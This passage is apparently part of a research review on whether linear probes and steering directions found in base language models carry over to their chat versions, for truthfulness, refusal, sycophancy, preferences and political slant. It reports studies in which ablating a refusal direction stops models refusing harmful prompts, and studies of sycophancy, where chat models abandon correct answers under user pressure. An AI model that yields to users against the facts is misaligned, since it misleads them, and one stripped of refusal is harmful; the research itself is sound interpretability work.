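On statements about cities, the base probe classified 95.9% of the Instruct model's activations correctly, and Instruct's own probe classified 94.7% correctly. On assorted scientific facts, the figures were 80.9% and 82.5%. Across the six sets, the base probe did between 2.3 percentage points worse and 3.8 points better than Instruct's own. The base probe can do better because every test is on a new subject, and Instruct's own probe may have overfitted to its five training subjects. On cities, the base probe was also more accurate on Instruct's activations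 than on the base model's, where it reached 81.1%. Tuning seems to have separated true from false statements more cleanly along a direction that already existed in the base model.

The steering results agree. Du and colleagues added or subtracted the truthfulness direction and measured how far the model's answer moved towards the opposite verdict:

effect = (P̃ − P) / (1 − P)

Here P is the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) on false statements before steering, and P̃ is the same average after steering. An effect of 1 means the steered model confidently labels the false statements true. On cities, the base direction had an effect of 0.90 in Instruct, compared with 0.88 for Instruct's own direction, and the two effects differed by at most 0.04 on the other sets. The chat model therefore still uses this direction when it labels statements true or false, which probe accuracy alone could not have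 shown.

For refusal, Du and colleagues took the difference of means between 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They added it on harmless prompts to cause refusals and ablated it on harmful prompts to prevent them. The table gives the share of answers that began with a refusal phrase.

| Model | Harmless, unsteered | Harmless, own direction added | Harmless, base direction added | Harmful, unsteered | Harmful, own direction ablated | Harmful, base direction ablated |
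|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1% | 59% | 59% | 21% | 17% | 17% |
| SFT (Tulu 3) | 1% | 100% | 85% | 99% | 79% | 99% |
| Instruct | 0% | 100% | 8% | 98% | 1% | 95% |

The base direction had almost no effect in Instruct. Adding it produced refusals on 8% of harmless prompts, compared with 100% for Instruct's own direction, and ablating it still left Instruct refusing 95% of harmful prompts. Du and colleagues added each direction at its original length, so a short base vector could explain the 8%, but not the ablation result, because ablation doesn't depend on the vector's length.

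The 85% in the SFT model is harder to explain, since the same vector caused only 59% refusals in the base model. Du and colleagues suggest that the SFT model is generally more inclined to refuse and that DPO later reduced this tendency in Instruct. That is possible, but the difference between 85% and 8% could also come from the two developers' data. If the SFT model refuses very easily, a random vector of the same length might also cause refusals, and a test would settle this. The SFT direction transferred well to Instruct when added, causing 98% refusals, but less well when ablated, leaving 36%.

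Two features of the experiment could exaggerate the change. First, the base direction had little control over refusal even in the base model, where ablating it lowered refusals only from 21% to 17%, so it was unlikely to control refusal in another model. Second, Du and colleagues took each model's direction from the token where it was most effective, and these tokens differed. In Llama, they took the base direction from the fourth-last token of a plain "User" and "Assistant" format, and the Instruct direction from the last token of the official template.

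Du and colleagues' results on other models suggest that token position only partly explains the failure to transfer. In Gemma 2 9B, they took both directions from the last token of nearly identical templates, and the base direction still failed, producing refusals on 9% of harmless prompts, compared with 75% for the chat model's own direction. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B, ablating the base direction cut refusals of harmful prompts from 85% to 13%, while ablating the chat model's own direction cut them to 4%. Transfer therefore mostly succeeded for ablation in Qwen, although Du and colleagues describe it as unsuccessful in both families.

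### A direction that transfers only backwards

These results suggest that tuning creates the refusal mechanism. *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same Qwen and Gemma models. Three base models refused an average of 48% of 100 harmful requests, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Both kinds of model refused 3% of harmless requests.

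Adding the chat model's refusal direction to the base models made them refuse most harmful requests, and ablating it in the Qwen and Gemma base models nearly eliminated their refusals. Kissane and colleagues concluded that tuning had strengthened a mechanism these base models already had.

Both findings can hold at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an activation has one coordinate for dangerous subject matter and another for refusal, and that a model refuses when the refusal coordinate is high enough. In the base model, harmful and harmless prompts differ mostly in subject, so subracting the mean harmless activation from the mean harmful one gives (4, 0.5). In the chat model, the prompts differ mostly in refusal, and the same subtraction gives (1, 4). Adding the chat model's vector to the base model's activations raises refusal by 4, while adding the base model's vector to the chat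 model's activations raises it by only 0.5. The cosine between the vectors is 0.36, but the refusal coordinate is the same in both models. Tuning has changed only how strongly harmful prompts activate it.

Neither study tested this explanation, but it matters when probing for attitudes. A base model's activations on "Abortion access in America should be" may vary far more with subject and genre than with political slant. A probe trained on them could then fail in the chat model even if tuning left the partisan feature unchanged, so it's worth testing transfer both from base to chat and from chat to base before concluding that tuning changed the feature.

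The third model, LLaMA 1 7B, fits the idea of a strengthened mechanism less well. The base model refused about half of the harmful requests, and ablating the direction did not stop it. Its refusals were often short and blunt, while its chat version, Vicuna, moralized at length. Adding the base model's own direction often produced another kind of refusal, in which the model claimed that it did not understand the request or could not fulfill it. In Vicuna, ablation worked with the chat direction but not with the base one. LLaMA 1's web data predates ChatGPT, whereas the pre-training data of Qwen and Gemma may contain ChatGPT's answers, from which those base models could have learned to refuse in its style. Kissane and colleagues also note that LLaMA 1 is less capable, which could explain the difference.

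In the comments on their post, other researchers questioned whether recent base models are trained only on ordinary web text, since developers filter the data and sometimes add synthetic instructions. This also matters for political attitudes. If a base model was trained on many balanced chatbot answers about abortion, some of the neutrality attributed to post-training may already be present in the base model.

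### Judgements that chat models decline to state

Refusal is a behaviour rather than an attitude. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) came closer to attitudes by studying judgements that chat models often decline to give about people and groups. They asked numerical questions about each of 222 countries and territories, 939 occupations, 2,282 political leaders and 1,000 invented names. Examples include the average IQ of people in an occupation and the percentage who regularly lie at work. Many of these questions have no sound true answer, and the researchers wanted only the number a model would produce.

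The chat models were Gemma 2 in two sizes and Yi 6B. They declined 63% of the questions on average, but the larger Gemma declined every question about dishonesty in an occupation and none about yearly income. Shrivastava and Holtzman elicited the withheld answers and used them as labels.

The activations came from the last token of a different text, "This document describes" followed by the name of the country, occupation or person. This text doesn't mention IQ or dishonesty, so a probe that predicts the model's answer must use something the model computes about the entity unprompted. This avoids a common weakness of probes on political text, where the wording alone is enough to predict the label.

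They fitted a ridge probe for each attribute at each layer, then reported, for each attribute, how well the best layer's predictions correlated with the model's answers on held-out entities. In the larger Gemma, the correlations for occupations were around 0.7 on most attributes and above 0.9 on some. The smaller models' correlations were lower, though many were about 0.6. For a country's average IQ, the correlation exceeded 0.8 in all three models. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they chose the best layer using the same data on which they reported the results.

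To test transfer, Shrivastava and Holtzman trained probes on the activations and answers of the base models, which answered the questions when asked directly. They then applied the probes to the chat models' activations and compared the predictions with the answers the chat models had withheld. For countries and for many attributes of occupations, the base probes did about as well as probes trained on the chat models. An association between an occupation and a particular level of intelligence therefore survived the training that taught the model not to state it.

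Transfer often failed for political leaders and invented names. In many of these cases the chat model's own probe was also poor, so there was little information to transfer, and the failure is not evidence of rewriting. For example, a model has no basis for associating an invented person with a particular daily step count, and any number it gives may depend on the wording of the question.

The design also requires the two models to give the same answers. If tuning changed the chat model's answer about an occupation, a base probe could detect the old association perfectly and still predict the new answer badly. A study of attitude change would benefit from also scoring the same predictions against the base model's answers. High agreement with the base answers and low agreement with the chat answers would suggest that the chat model still represents the old association even though its answers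 have changed.

To see whether the chat models use these associations, Shrivastava and Holtzman had them choose between pairs of entities, such as which of two countries has more income inequality. They sampled 15,000 pairs for each attribute and fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each entity i a strength sᵢ such that

P(i chosen over j) = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + exp(sⱼ))

In the larger Gemma, the rank correlation between these strengths and the probe's predictions exceeded 0.7 for two attributes of an occupation, its average IQ and its share of women. Base probes had also transferred best on these two attributes.

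Shrivastava and Holtzman take this as evidence that the models actively use the associations. This is weaker evidence than Du and colleagues' steering, because they did not change the activations to see whether the choices changed too. The comparisons used probes trained on the chat models, and the models also had to be induced to make most of these choices. A shared cause could also produce the correlation. If a model's answers about national IQ depend on its impression of a country's wealth, a probe that reads wealth would predict both those answers and the choices.

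### When the mean shifts

Tuning can add roughly the same vector to every activation, regardless of the text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on a narrow subject leaves such a bias, which is detectable even in a comparison between the tuned chat model and the original base model. A constant shift can ruin a probe's accuracy without changing the attitude the probe measures.

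Suppose activations have two coordinates, the first for political slant and the second for formality. The probe learned the weights (1, 0.5) because progressive texts in its training set happened to be slightly more formal. It predicts "progressive" when the score is above 0. Tuning doesn't change the slant but adds 6 to the formality of every text, which raises each score by 0.5 × 6 = 3.

| Text | Base activation | Base score | Chat activation | Chat score | Chat score minus 3 |
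|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive 1 | (2, 0) | 2 | (2, 6) | 5 | 2 |
| Progressive 2 | (1, 1) | 1.5 | (1, 7) | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Progressive 3 | (1, −1) | 0.5 | (1, 5) | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Conservative 1 | (−2, 0) | −2 | (−2, 6) | 1 | −2 |
| Conservative 2 | (−1, 1) | −0.5 | (−1, 7) | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Conservative 3 | (−1, −1) | −1.5 | (−1, 5) | 1.5 | −1.5 |

In the base model, the probe classifies all six texts correctly. In the chat model, every score is positive, so the probe labels all six progressive and its accuracy drops to 50%. But every progressive text scores higher than every conservative one, so the AUC is 1 in both models. Someone who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the chat model no longer represents political slant.

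Moving the threshold fixes this. The six chat scores average 3, and subtracting that average from each one restores every score and 100% accuracy. This needs no labels, but it assumes that the texts are balanced. If the test set held only the three progressive texts and the first conservative one, the average would be 3.5 and the third progressive text would score exactly at the threshold.

With labels, a researcher can rescale instead:

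s′ = (s − m₋) / (m₊ − m₋)

where m₋ and m₊ are the average chat scores of conservative and progressive texts. Conservative texts then average 0, progressive texts average 1, and the threshold is 0.5. In the example m₋ is 5/3 and m₊ is 13/3, so the threshold again corresponds to a raw score of 3. The texts used for rescaling should be separate from those used for testing.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) used this rescaling for a truth probe trained on plain text and applied to statements inside the chat template. At the chosen layers, the probe ranked true statements above false ones with an AUC of 0.92 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 in Qwen3 8B, and only the offset had changed. In Llama this held only in the deeper layers, and the probe fell to chance between layers 24 and 30. The weights were the same in both conditions, so researchers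 comparing a base model on plain text with a chat model in its template at layer 28 could mistake an effect of formatting for an effect of tuning.

The same thing happens when people tune chat models further. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that a frozen probe for harmful requests kept an AUC of 0.75 to 0.995, but its accuracy at the old threshold often fell close to chance. Recalibration partly restored the accuracy. They also found that the original base models separated the same prompts almost as well.

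Recentring can remove the very change in attitude being studied. If tuning moved the model's treatment of every political text to the left, subtracting the average score would erase that shift. The neutral stems from the earlier specification, such as the one about kitchen walls, provide a baseline. If their scores rise by 3 points and those of the political stems rise by 5, then 3 of the 5 points are probably a general effect of tuning, and the other 2 deserve investigation.

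Neither AUC nor correlation changes when every score rises by the same amount or is halved. Shrivastava and Holtzman's correlations therefore can't show whether a chat model's judgement of an occupation became harsher or milder overall. It is best to report the average score and the gap m₊ − m₋ as well, because the gap would reveal an attitude feature that weakened but kept its direction.

Near its upper end the AUC is also insensitive to partial losses. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, and D is the distance between the two averages in units of that width, then

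AUC = Φ(D / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 0.93 corresponds to a separation of about 2.09. Losing a tenth of that separation lowers the AUC only to 0.91, which is easy to dismiss as noise.

### How far a direction can turn

Du and colleagues found a high cosine between the base and Instruct directions for truthfulness and a low one for refusal, in line with their transfer results. But the cosine doesn't always predict how well a probe transfers. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models from the Llama and Qwen families and applied them to the developers' chat versions. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had turned by 17 to 34 degrees, yet the AUC, which was 0.88 to 0.93 on the base models, changed by only −0.006 to +0.027.

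Tsatsos made the same comparison with reasoning models that DeepSeek trained from the same bases on another model's outputs. The direction turned by 30 to 35 degrees. If rotation were the only source of loss, and the two classes formed round clouds of equal size, the old probe would have kept 82% to 86% of the separation achieved by the new model's own probe, but it kept 88% to 98%. Directions built from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt contains a capitalized word, turned by similar amounts, so the rotation was mostly a general effect of the training. A study of attitudes needs similar controls, because a partisan direction that turned by 30 degrees might have turned no more than unrelated directions did.

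A direction can turn without affecting the probe when it turns towards coordinates in which the texts hardly vary. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, correct for this by weighting the cosine by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test activations:

cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / √[(uᵀΣu)(vᵀΣv)]

The probes u = (1, 1) and v = (1, −1) are perpendicular, so their ordinary cosine is 0. If the first coordinate has a variance of 100 across the texts, the second has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated, the weighted cosine is (100 − 1)/(100 + 1) = 0.98. The probes rank the texts almost identically because they disagree only on the second coordinate, which varies little compared with the first.

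Ying and colleagues trained truth probes on one kind of statement and tested them on others within the same model. The weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe transferred, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. Nobody has shown that the weighted cosine predicts transfer between base and chat models as well, but the same reasoning applies. A few coordinates with very large values can also dominate an ordinary cosine. Tsatsos found that unscaled cosines in one model pair ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts were included, and he did not interpret them.

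Tuning can also change how two directions relate. In the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, Ying and colleagues' factual truth probes detected sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer for the user's, with an AUC of 0.74. In the chat versions, similar probes reached only 0.62 and 0.59. A transfer test on factual truth alone would have missed this change, since Du and colleagues found that direction nearly unchanged. A study of agreement with a user's politics would therefore need to test whether the partisan probe still works on text in which the model is deferring to someone.

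### What the probe may be reading

A probe for an attitude can succeed by detecting the subject, the genre or a few telling words instead of the attitude itself. Tsatsos checked for this with a classifier given only the text of each prompt. On a test set whose safe prompts deliberately contain alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", the text classifier reached an AUC of 0.73, well below the probes. On a second set it reached 0.64, and the probe on Llama 3.1 8B was only 0.03 better. The base probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. If a probe detects alarming wording rather than harm, its transfer shows that the chat model still represents that wording, but gives little evidence about whether the model represents harm.

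It is easy to make the same mistake with political text. A probe trained on tweets by Democrats and Republicans learns to recognize a tweet's party. A chat model needs that ability to summarize a debate fairly, so the probe should transfer however the model became neutral. Researchers can distinguish between accounts of how that happened by testing whether the probe still responds to a stem that doesn't yet take a side, such as "Abortion access in America should be", when the base model is about to argue for one. They should also run a text-only classifier trained on the same tweets on the same stems, and credit the probe only with what it detects beyond that classifier.

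Even a probe that reads the attitude itself may be reading information the model doesn't use, because researchers train the probe separately from the model (*Probing Classifiers*, 2021). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of information left over from earlier processing that later layers never use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) documents a case in vision models that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the activations at the objects' positions, but swapping those activations had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, swapping them changed the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count.

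Ying and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a language model. One direction separated true from false statements of every kind they tested, but steering along it made the model's answers slightly worse. Directions specific to one kind of statement generalized less well but were better for steering. Researchers who choose the probe that generalizes best can therefore pick a direction that the model does not act on.

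Downstream gating predicts that the chat model contains information it doesn't use, but information that never affected the base model's answers would look the same. To support gating, a study needs to show that steering along the direction changes the base model's text but has little effect on the chat model's. It first needs to check that the chat model can still produce partisan text when prompted or steered in some other way.

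Nobody has yet published this comparison in full for partisanship. *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026) trained a probe on congressional tweets in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and reached an AUC of 0.945, although the model named the correct party only 64.4% of the time when asked directly. Tam projected the base model's activations onto the probe's direction and cautions that the resulting scores have no definite partisan meaning without a probe trained on the base model. The same tweets would be enough to train one. Applying it alongside Instruct's own probe to Instruct's activations on the political stems, and subtracting the shift on neutral stems, would show whether those activations still contain the slant that the base model was about to express.

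## Testing for a direction that tuning may have created

The transfer tests so far start from a direction found in the base model, so they cannot find one that exists only in the chat model. Starting from the behaviour is also difficult, because a base model that never shows it provides no examples for training a probe. In an extreme case, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B followed the misleading cue 11 times and kept the right answer 3,162 times on one set of multiple-choice questions. A difference of means needs a reliable average for each group, and 11 examples are too few for that in a space with thousands of coordinates.

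### Borrowing the chat model's labels

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, get around this by taking the labels from the chat model and the activations from the base model. Each question has two versions, identical except that one contains a cue towards a wrong answer, such as "I've grown to believe that C is the answer". They keep the questions that the chat model answers correctly without the cue. They label a question "flipped" if the cue makes the chat model switch to the suggested letter, and "resisted" if it keeps the right answer.

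They then run the same prompts through the base model and record its activations at the last token in every layer. The direction is the difference between the mean activations for flipped and resisted questions. They compute it on three question sets and test it on a fourth to see whether it generalizes.

Such a probe could succeed without detecting the cue at all. Chat models may give in more often on hard questions, and base activations may reflect how hard a question is. Gupta and colleagues therefore train a second probe with the same labels on the base model's activations for the cue-free versions, and subtract:

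cue gap = AUC(with cue) − AUC(without cue)

For example, if the probes reach 0.60 and 0.58, the gap is only 0.02, and nearly everything the first probe detected was already in the question.

They applied this to the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B, using seven kinds of cue. One is the usual test of sycophancy, in which the user suggests an answer. The others are an irrelevant argument, an irrelevant fact, solved examples with wrong answers, two sets of solved examples with a misleading pattern, and a fake earlier turn in which the assistant chose the wrong letter.

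### A weak signal in four base models

The method worked in the chat models. The average AUC was between 0.69 and 0.82, depending on the model, and subtracting the direction restored the right answer on 7% to 20% of flipped questions, compared with under 5% for a random direction.

In raw counts, four of the five base models flipped 0.2% to 3.9% as often as their chat versions, but the base models had far fewer usable questions because they initially answered fewer correctly. Among questions that a model either flipped on or resisted, the difference was still very large, with the four base models flipping on 0.3% to 7.6% and their chat versions on 32% to 65%.

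The cue gaps in these base models were between +0.01 and +0.09, and Mistral's was indistinguishable from zero. The base directions had cosines of 0.04 to 0.10 with the chat directions. Gupta and colleagues conclude from these low cosines that tuning reoriented the signal as well as amplifying it. The evidence for reorientation is weak, because when a probe barely beats chance, its direction is mostly noise, and noise has a low cosine with almost any direction.

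OLMo's intermediate checkpoints show that the change happened during SFT. The base model flipped on 5.3% of known questions, and the SFT model flipped on 57.7%. The SFT model's directions had an average cosine of 0.83 with the final model's and were about equally accurate. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, found a similar pattern on three sycophancy benchmarks. In all three model families they tested, the SFT checkpoint's score was at least 92% of the score after preference training.

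Qwen was the exception, with its base model flipping on 54% of usable questions and its chat model on only 24%. Gupta and colleagues note that Qwen's developers used earlier chat models to filter its pre-training data and write some of it, so the base model may have learned the habit from chatbot text. Comparing two checkpoints cannot test this explanation.

### How much stronger the signal becomes

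Gupta and colleagues describe the change as a three- to fivefold amplification. But they measure the chat signal against random directions and the base signal against cue-free prompts, a stricter baseline. Their results for each cue allow a comparison on the same scale. The table gives AUCs averaged over the four families other than Qwen. The last column is the ratio of chat to base AUC after subtracting 0.5, the score expected by chance, from each.

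| Cue | Chat model | Base model | Base model without cue | Ratio above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 1.7 |
| Irrelevant argument | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 2.7 |
| Irrelevant fact | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 3.6 |
| Examples with wrong answers | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 8.5 |
| Examples with a misleading pattern | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 9 |
| Fake earlier answer | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 30 |
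| Average | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 3.6 |

The average ratio of 3.6 is within the claimed range, but it combines very different cases. For sycophancy, the chat signal is only 1.7 times as strong. For the last three cues, the ratio means little because the base AUC is so close to chance that a change of 0.01 would alter the ratio greatly.

Using the cue-free prompts as the baseline for both models again gives a ratio of 1.7 for sycophancy, and 4.6 on average. This calculation uses the base model's cue-free score for the chat models too, because Gupta and colleagues do not report one for them. The chat models' score could well be higher, because a chat model's activations on a cue-free prompt may reflect its confidence in the answer, and a less confident model is easier to sway. A higher baseline would shrink the chat signal and lower both ratios.

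For the cue closest to a stated attitude, the base model already contained a good part of the signal, so tuning is better described as amplifying the signal than creating it.

### What borrowed labels miss

The chat probe also has an advantage unrelated to how strongly either model represents the cue. It predicts the chat model's behaviour from that model's own activations, while the base probe has to predict the same behaviour from the base model's activations. If the base model had a direction that tracked when it gave in, but it gave in on different questions from the chat model, the chat model's labels could be random with respect to that direction, and the base probe would score 0.5.

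Qwen's base model gives in constantly, and a direction trained on that model's own flips restored the right answer 7.4 times as often as a random direction. Yet with labels from the chat model, the cue gap was −0.03. The protocol therefore found no cue-specific signal in a base model that has both the behaviour and a direction that affects it. A small gap in the other four base models does not show that they lack such a direction.

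Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, give a reason to expect such mismatches. They followed 30 models through 741 checkpoints, planting a moral verdict as the assistant's first answer and then having the user disagree. In most of the models, yielding was already present before post-training. They then asked how well an earlier checkpoint predicts which questions the finished model yields on, using

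I = 1 − (error with the checkpoint's yielding included) / (error without it)

Both predictions also use the answers the checkpoint gives when nobody disagrees, so the score I measures only what its response to pressure adds. The score is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 if the checkpoint's yielding adds nothing.

For six finished models that share a base with other chat models, the base model scored at most 0.15 when the user stated an opposing opinion, the finished model's own DPO checkpoint scored 0.85 to 0.98, and another chat model trained from the same base scored at most 0.44. A model's own post-training therefore largely determines which questions it yields on, and even a closely related chat model would supply poor labels.

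For base models and related chat models, a linear readout of the residual stream reduced the prediction error by up to a further 26 percentage points. Base activations can therefore contain information about the chat model's later yielding that is not visible in the base model's behaviour.

### Whether the base models really hold out

The premise that base models rarely give in is itself in dispute. Yang and colleagues found that base models sided with the user's stated opinion in 71% to 72% of answers that took a clear position, where choosing at random would give 50%. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion on factual questions, using four of the five families in Gupta and colleagues' study. They separate how firmly a model holds its answer from how far a suggestion moves it:

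lead = log P(own answer) − log P(suggested answer), without the suggestion

push = lead without the suggestion − lead with it

The model flips only if the push is at least as large as the original lead. Suppose a base model has a lead of 1 and a suggestion pushes it by 1.5, while its chat version has a lead of 5 and the same suggestion pushes it by 3. Only the base model flips, although the suggestion moved the chat model twice as far.

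Post-training made the median lead two to twenty times larger. As a result, the chat models flipped less often than their base models when a user suggested an answer, which is the opposite of what Gupta and colleagues found. A professor's claim also moved the base models more than an unreliable stranger's did. Yao and colleagues made ten such comparisons across all the models and datasets, and the base and chat versions agreed on the direction in 196 of 200 cases.

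Differences in prompt format may explain the conflict. Yao and colleagues' prompts end with "Answer:", after which a letter is the natural next token, and their base models were nearly as accurate as the chat models on MMLU, a set of exam questions. Gupta and colleagues' user message ends with an instruction to reply with a single letter. They had 971 usable pairs for Llama's chat version on the MMLU questions with a suggested answer, but only 159 for the base version. A base model that chose "A" almost regardless of the question, as Liu and colleagues found with survey questions, would be right about a quarter of the time and would hardly ever change its answer in response to a suggestion. This would fit the pair counts, but they can't confirm that it happened.

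If it is right, a researcher can avoid relying on flips by training a regression probe to predict the base model's push on each question from its activations, then applying the probe to the chat model. The push can be measured on every question, even if the base model never changes its answer. This method needs no borrowed labels, and neither group tried it.

Borrowed labels remain useful for behaviour that is new. One candidate, which Yao and colleagues found, is abandoning a correct answer when the user only says "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". The base models mostly kept their answers, while every chat model abandoned correct answers more often than its base did, however firmly it had held them. Gupta and colleagues left this cue out because its five-turn format didn't suit their method.

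Tuning can produce a new behaviour using a direction the base model already has. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) studied backtracking, in which a reasoning model drops one line of thought and tries another. A steering vector computed from the base model's activations made the reasoning model backtrack about as well as the reasoning model's own vector did, and the two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Neither vector made the base model backtrack. Tuning seems to have connected an existing direction to a new output. A base model with a low flip rate could likewise already have the relevant direction, and steering the chat model with the base-derived direction would test for this.

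### A preference vector and a text-only baseline

A probe trained on chat-derived labels, like the probes on political tweets, may detect a text's subject or wording instead of the model's attitude toward it. The cue-free control does not solve this when the attitude is toward the text itself, because there is no separate cue to remove.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, addressed this with a text encoder, a separate model that turns a passage into a vector representing its content. They had the chat versions of Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B choose between pairs of tasks, such as solving a problem or writing a story. From these choices they estimated a utility for each of 6,000 tasks, which was higher for tasks the model picked more often. They trained one probe to predict the utilities from the chat model's activations and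 another to predict them from the encoder's vectors. Any accuracy the first probe has beyond the second's may reflect something other than a description of the task.

Gemma's probe predicted task utilities with a correlation of 0.87 on new tasks and 0.83 on tasks from topics left out of its training. For Qwen's probe, the correlations were 0.94 and 0.87. Both probes predicted utilities better than the encoder did, by a wider margin on the left-out topics.

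The harder test changed the preference while keeping the task the same. Gilg and colleagues took 500 harmful requests, paired each with a harmless one on the same subject, and supplied a reply that complied. With no persona, the Gemma probe scored the harmful member of each pair 4.52 points lower on average. When the prompt described a cruel character who enjoys suffering, the probe scored the harmful member 1.15 points higher. The encoder received the same conversations, including the persona, and its difference shrank from −3.23 to −1.01 but stayed negative.

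This is good evidence that the direction tracks more than subject matter, but the result is narrow. The difference changed sign only in Gemma at the end of the supplied reply. It shrank towards zero in Gemma at the end of the user's message, and in Qwen at both positions. The encoder was also better than the Gemma probe at separating harmful from harmless requests at the end of the user's message, and its score for true and false statements did reverse under an instruction to lie. Gilg and colleagues accept that a probe trained on utilities can pick up some evaluation even from an encoder.

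In Gemma, steering with the direction, by adding it to the tokens of one task and subtracting it from those of the other, moved the probability of choosing the first task from about 0.01 to 0.99. Removing the direction changed only 1% to 2% of choices, so it can control a choice without being necessary for one. In a small trial on Qwen, steering had almost no effect, although the probe was more accurate there than in Gemma.

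### How one direction can carry opposite attitudes

The same Gemma vector, trained with no persona, also steered choices under six personas. On open-ended questions, it made the cruel persona crueller but had no measurable effect on the ordinary assistant's cruelty. The direction seems to represent something like "what the current persona favours", which depends on the context.

A political example with invented numbers shows the consequence. Let s be +1 for a text about expanding abortion access and −1 for one about banning abortion. Let w be +1 if the implied author is progressive and −1 if conservative. The activation along an approval direction is

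v = w · s

Later layers produce favourable text when v is positive. With a progressive author, v is +1 for access and −1 for bans. With a conservative author, these values swap, but the direction and its effect on the text stay the same.

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on the progressive author to tell access texts from ban texts. Its AUC is 1 on the progressive author and 0 on the conservative author, because every text gets the opposite score. On an equal mixture of authors its AUC is 0.5, the same as if the direction did not exist. A base model reading plain text meets many kinds of author, while a chat model usually writes as one character. If tuning only fixed w, a probe could fail in the base model and work in the chat model, and the direction would look new. Researchers can check for this by grouping the base model's texts by implied author before calculating the AUC. An AUC well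 below 0.5 in one group would show that the direction is present with its sign reversed.

Gilg and colleagues' political results fit this only in part. They turned survey items into first-person opinions and read the probe's score after the model had apparently stated each one. In Qwen, the difference in score between left-wing and right-wing statements reversed when the persona changed from Democratic to Republican. In Gemma, the difference was large under the Democratic persona and close to zero under the Republican one. The encoder also separated the two kinds of statement about as well as the probes did, so the evidence is weaker for politics than for harm.

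Changing the weights may have a different effect from changing the prompt. When Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen to be a sadist, a probe trained on the default assistant predicted the sadist's preferences with a correlation of −0.10, and a probe trained on the sadist predicted the assistant's with a correlation of +0.05. They contrast this with typical correlations of 0.4 to 0.7 between prompted personas and suggest that fine-tuning installed a partly separate preference structure. But the assistant's probe reached only 0.24 on the cruel character, the closest prompted comparison. That test also used Gemma, so the sadist's lower correlations could come from the difference in model or from how extreme the character is, as well as from the fine-tuning.

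### The missing base comparison

Gilg and colleagues' paper includes no pretrained model in its main text or appendices, so it cannot show whether post-training created the preference vector. An earlier write-up of the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, has a partial comparison. It used the borrowed-label protocol, training a probe on base Gemma's activations with chat Gemma's choices as labels. On unfamiliar topics, the base probe's predictions correlated at 0.63 with the chat model's preferences, compared with 0.82 for the chat model's own probe and 0.35 for a small text encoder.

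Most of what the base probe detected could be task content. The base model seems to do much better than a description of the task alone, but a reader objected in the comments that the encoder used for that comparison was far too small, and a stronger one nearly matched the base model. The gap between base and chat is also hard to interpret, because the base probe read the last token of the prompt and the chat probe read a marker that opens a turn. The project's author suggested that post-training may teach a model to gather information at such markers, and a reader agreed that this would be hard to rule out.

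A study of political neutrality could combine these controls. The labels would record whether Llama 3.1 8B Instruct takes a side on each of several hundred political questions or lists both. One probe would predict the labels from the base model's activations and another from a strong text encoder's vectors, and only the accuracy that the base activations add to the encoder's would count. A third probe would use activations from Tulu 3, which shares Instruct's base. If Tulu 3 predicts Instruct's neutrality no better than the base model does, the base model's low score may only reflect that the labels came from another model. Finally, the study would add the base-derived direction to Instruct's activations on questions where Instruct normally takes a side. If Instruct then lists both sides, and a random direction of the same length has no such effect, the direction existed before tuning.

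## Comparing features with one sparse autoencoder

A probe detects only the property that a researcher chose in advance. If tuning replaced partisan argument with lists of points, a partisanship probe would detect the drop in partisanship but miss the lists. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, so a researcher can run the same one on both models and see which latents became more or less active, without first choosing a property to look for.

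### The equations and the procedure

A common design is the TopK SAE. As Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, write it, the SAE computes

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder matrix W_enc gives every latent a raw score for the activation x. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero, so z lists the strengths of the active latents. Each column of W_dec is one latent's direction. To get x̂, the decoder adds the active latents' directions, weighted by their strengths, and the constant b_dec. Training adjusts both matrices and both constants to reduce the error ‖x − x̂‖².

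To compare two models, a researcher trains the SAE on one of them, usually the base model, and checks that it can also reconstruct the other model's activations. The usual measure is the fraction of variance unexplained:

FVU = mean ‖x − x̂‖² / mean ‖x − x̄‖²

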